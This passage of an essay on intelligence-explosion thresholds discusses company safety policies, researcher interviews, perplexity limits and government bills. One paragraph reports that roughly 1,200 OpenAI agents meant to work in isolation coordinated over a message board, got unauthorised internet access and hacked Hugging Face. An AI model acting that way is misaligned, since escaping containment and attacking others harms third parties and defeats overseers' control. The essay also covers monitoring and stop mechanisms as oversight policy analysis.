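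Events in 2026 support that concession. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, its Astra model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI rated this ability "Critical", the first time it had given any model that rating. If Cunningham and colleagues' calculation is right, at least one serious danger arrived before self-sustaining acceleration, which counts against the claim that this threshold alone settles the question of safety.

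James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas doubt that there will be a single self-improving mind. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, published in *Science* in March 2026, they expect intelligence to grow through many interacting agents. Chan and colleagues recount that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, coordinated over a makeshift message board, got unauthorised access to the internet and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. Threshold tests that examine one agent at a time could easily miss an ability that appears only when hundreds work together.

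### What AI researchers told interviewers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence of how AI researchers see the threshold. It is based on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers, the ones who agreed out of 182 invited. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were at universities, and five worked elsewhere.

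Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Eighteen thought it would amplify all the other risks, and 17 feared that AI would outpace people's ability to understand or control it. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, though 16 gave technical reasons to doubt that growth would be explosive.

The company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. University researchers more often saw major obstacles, such as the need for ideas that change a whole field. In explaining this split, participants said that people at companies had watched earlier objections fail and that company leaders encouraged them to discuss the subject. One participant said that anyone who raised it at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics replied that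 companies have investors to impress, and people at the companies acknowledged that believers tend to leave universities to join them. The split may therefore result as much from believers choosing to work at companies as from what researchers have seen in their jobs.

These numbers don't measure how common each view is among AI researchers. Field and colleagues found some participants by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement and others through personal contacts, including people they knew from an AI safety training programme, so the sample probably contains too many people who take the idea seriously. The interviews also predate the models that made AI research noticeably faster in 2026.

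The answers about policy are more useful than the head counts because they contain arguments. Participants disagreed about "red lines", which are limits that should trigger a strong response from companies or governments if crossed. One pointed out that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger it stands for. A test score, for example, is easy to check, but a model could reach it without being able to start an intelligence explosion. A former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Almost all participants favoured transparency, for example through compulsory reports on how far companies have automated their research.

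Of the 20 who gave a clear view on release, half expected companies to keep models this good at AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected public release. If companies do keep these models internal, a rule that applies only when a model is released might never cover the models that matter most.

### The line in company safety policies

Three leading companies include versions of this threshold in their safety policies. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind versions below come from their 2025 policies, and Anthropic's is the one that METR assessed in 2026.

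| Company | What triggers the threshold |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | A model as useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Anthropic | Progress at twice the earlier rate, with AI plausibly the cause |
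| Google DeepMind | AI that has substantially sped up AI progress, or that can replace any team of AI researchers at Google for a similar cost |

AI would almost certainly reach OpenAI's High threshold before self-sustaining acceleration, since High is equivalent to giving every researcher a good assistant, which is a much smaller change. But under the *Preparedness Framework*, reaching High restricts only a model's release, and a self-improvement loop can run entirely on unreleased models. The framework requires safeguards during development only when a model reaches Critical.

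OpenAI's threshold could be reached late. In Chan and colleagues' worked example, with r at 1.39, progress reaches twice its starting pace after about nine and a half months, five times after 15, and ten times after 17. If that starting pace is OpenAI's baseline and the fivefold pace has to last several months, progress would be more than ten times as fast by the time it triggered the threshold. The other trigger, a superhuman research scientist, might come sooner, but it could also come after the acceleration if people were still contributing when the loop began to sustain itself.

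Anthropic's threshold is a better early warning. The same example would reach it after about nine and a half months, and it could be reached before the loop sustained itself if AI gave research a large one-off boost. That may be happening now, since METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, while Cunningham and colleagues' calculation puts the loop below the point where it would sustain itself. But reaching the threshold wouldn't show whether the boost was a one-off or the start of an explosion. Google DeepMind's first trigger has the same strength and weakness, and its word "substantially" leaves the company more room for judgement.

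Companies can also change their thresholds. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI began to rewrite its framework in August, after Astra had come close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI still applied the rating two weeks later, and its new monitoring added about 20 per cent to computing costs, so it was not simply reducing its own burden. In November it published separate safeguards for research, internal use and release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), these include a way to stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Such a switch would work at any stage of the self-improvement loop if someone knew when to use it.

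### A limit on perplexity

Pachocki's November essay proposes perplexity as a measure that companies could use to decide when to stop. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next fragment of text after the first stage of training, and companies usually report its logarithm, the "loss". overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives OpenAI's losses as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next fragment a probability of about 37 per cent, and the newest model about 47 per cent. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, which corresponds to a probability of about 50 per cent.

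Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that on 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on AI companies to agree on such limits, with safeguards required before each step up. Companies would not pass a first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Such a limit has an advantage over a limit on compute, because better algorithms lower the loss even when the number of chips stays the same. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes this point but doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure.

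Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December with objections that The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) summarises. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so their figures are not comparable. A limit on the first stage of training would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. If that index uses roughly the same scale as Epoch AI's, the gap is about as large as Claude's entire gain in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, and a perplexity limit would have missed all of it.

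Companies could fix the first problem by agreeing on a shared test that none of them had trained on. The second is more serious for self-improvement, because today's research agents owe much of their skill to reinforcement learning. A loss limit could stop development before or after the loop became self-sustaining, depending on where companies set it, but they could not tell which from the loss alone. How fast loss falls might be more informative. OpenAI reports a steep acceleration in 2026, and Pachocki warns that an avalanche of basic advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027.

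The Rupture Brief notes that Altman and Brockman name no outside body to check compliance. Kaplan, by contrast, suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies. Without an outside check of this kind, each company would be measuring itself on a test nobody else could see, with billions of dollars depending on the result.

### Rules for governments

Chan and colleagues, who include Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, want governments to require companies to report the quantities that determine whether an explosion is possible. These include how companies divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI, how much of the research AI does, and how fast algorithms are improving. Existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover AI that companies use for their own research or don't specify what to report. Chan and colleagues' proposal is the only one that would supply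 the numbers in Cunningham and colleagues' condition, so it has the best chance of showing where the threshold is before companies reach it, though reporting alone wouldn't stop them from crossing it.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limits on how much AI capabilities may grow in a given period, outside checks before a company uses a new model internally, and ways to pause particular research jobs in data centres. Governments would have to prepare these powers beforehand, because an intelligence explosion would outpace ordinary lawmaking. The powers could also do harm. For example, a badly designed rule might let a government slow every company except one it favoured.

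An older proposal, the Beijing consensus statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, would forbid AI to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Field and colleagues cite it as a sign that many decision-makers already treat self-improvement as a red line. The ban would cover a system that escaped and began to modify itself, but not a company whose managers approved every step of an accelerating loop, which is the case most of the evidence concerns.

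Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals from members of the US Congress, none of which is law. All three would let the government block dangerous models, but Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, but by then the model might have spent months helping to build its successor. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to what Chan and colleagues suggest. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, so it could act before the loop sustained itself. However, most of its measures would not start for 18 months, and in Chan and colleagues' example, progress is already ten times as fast after 17 months.
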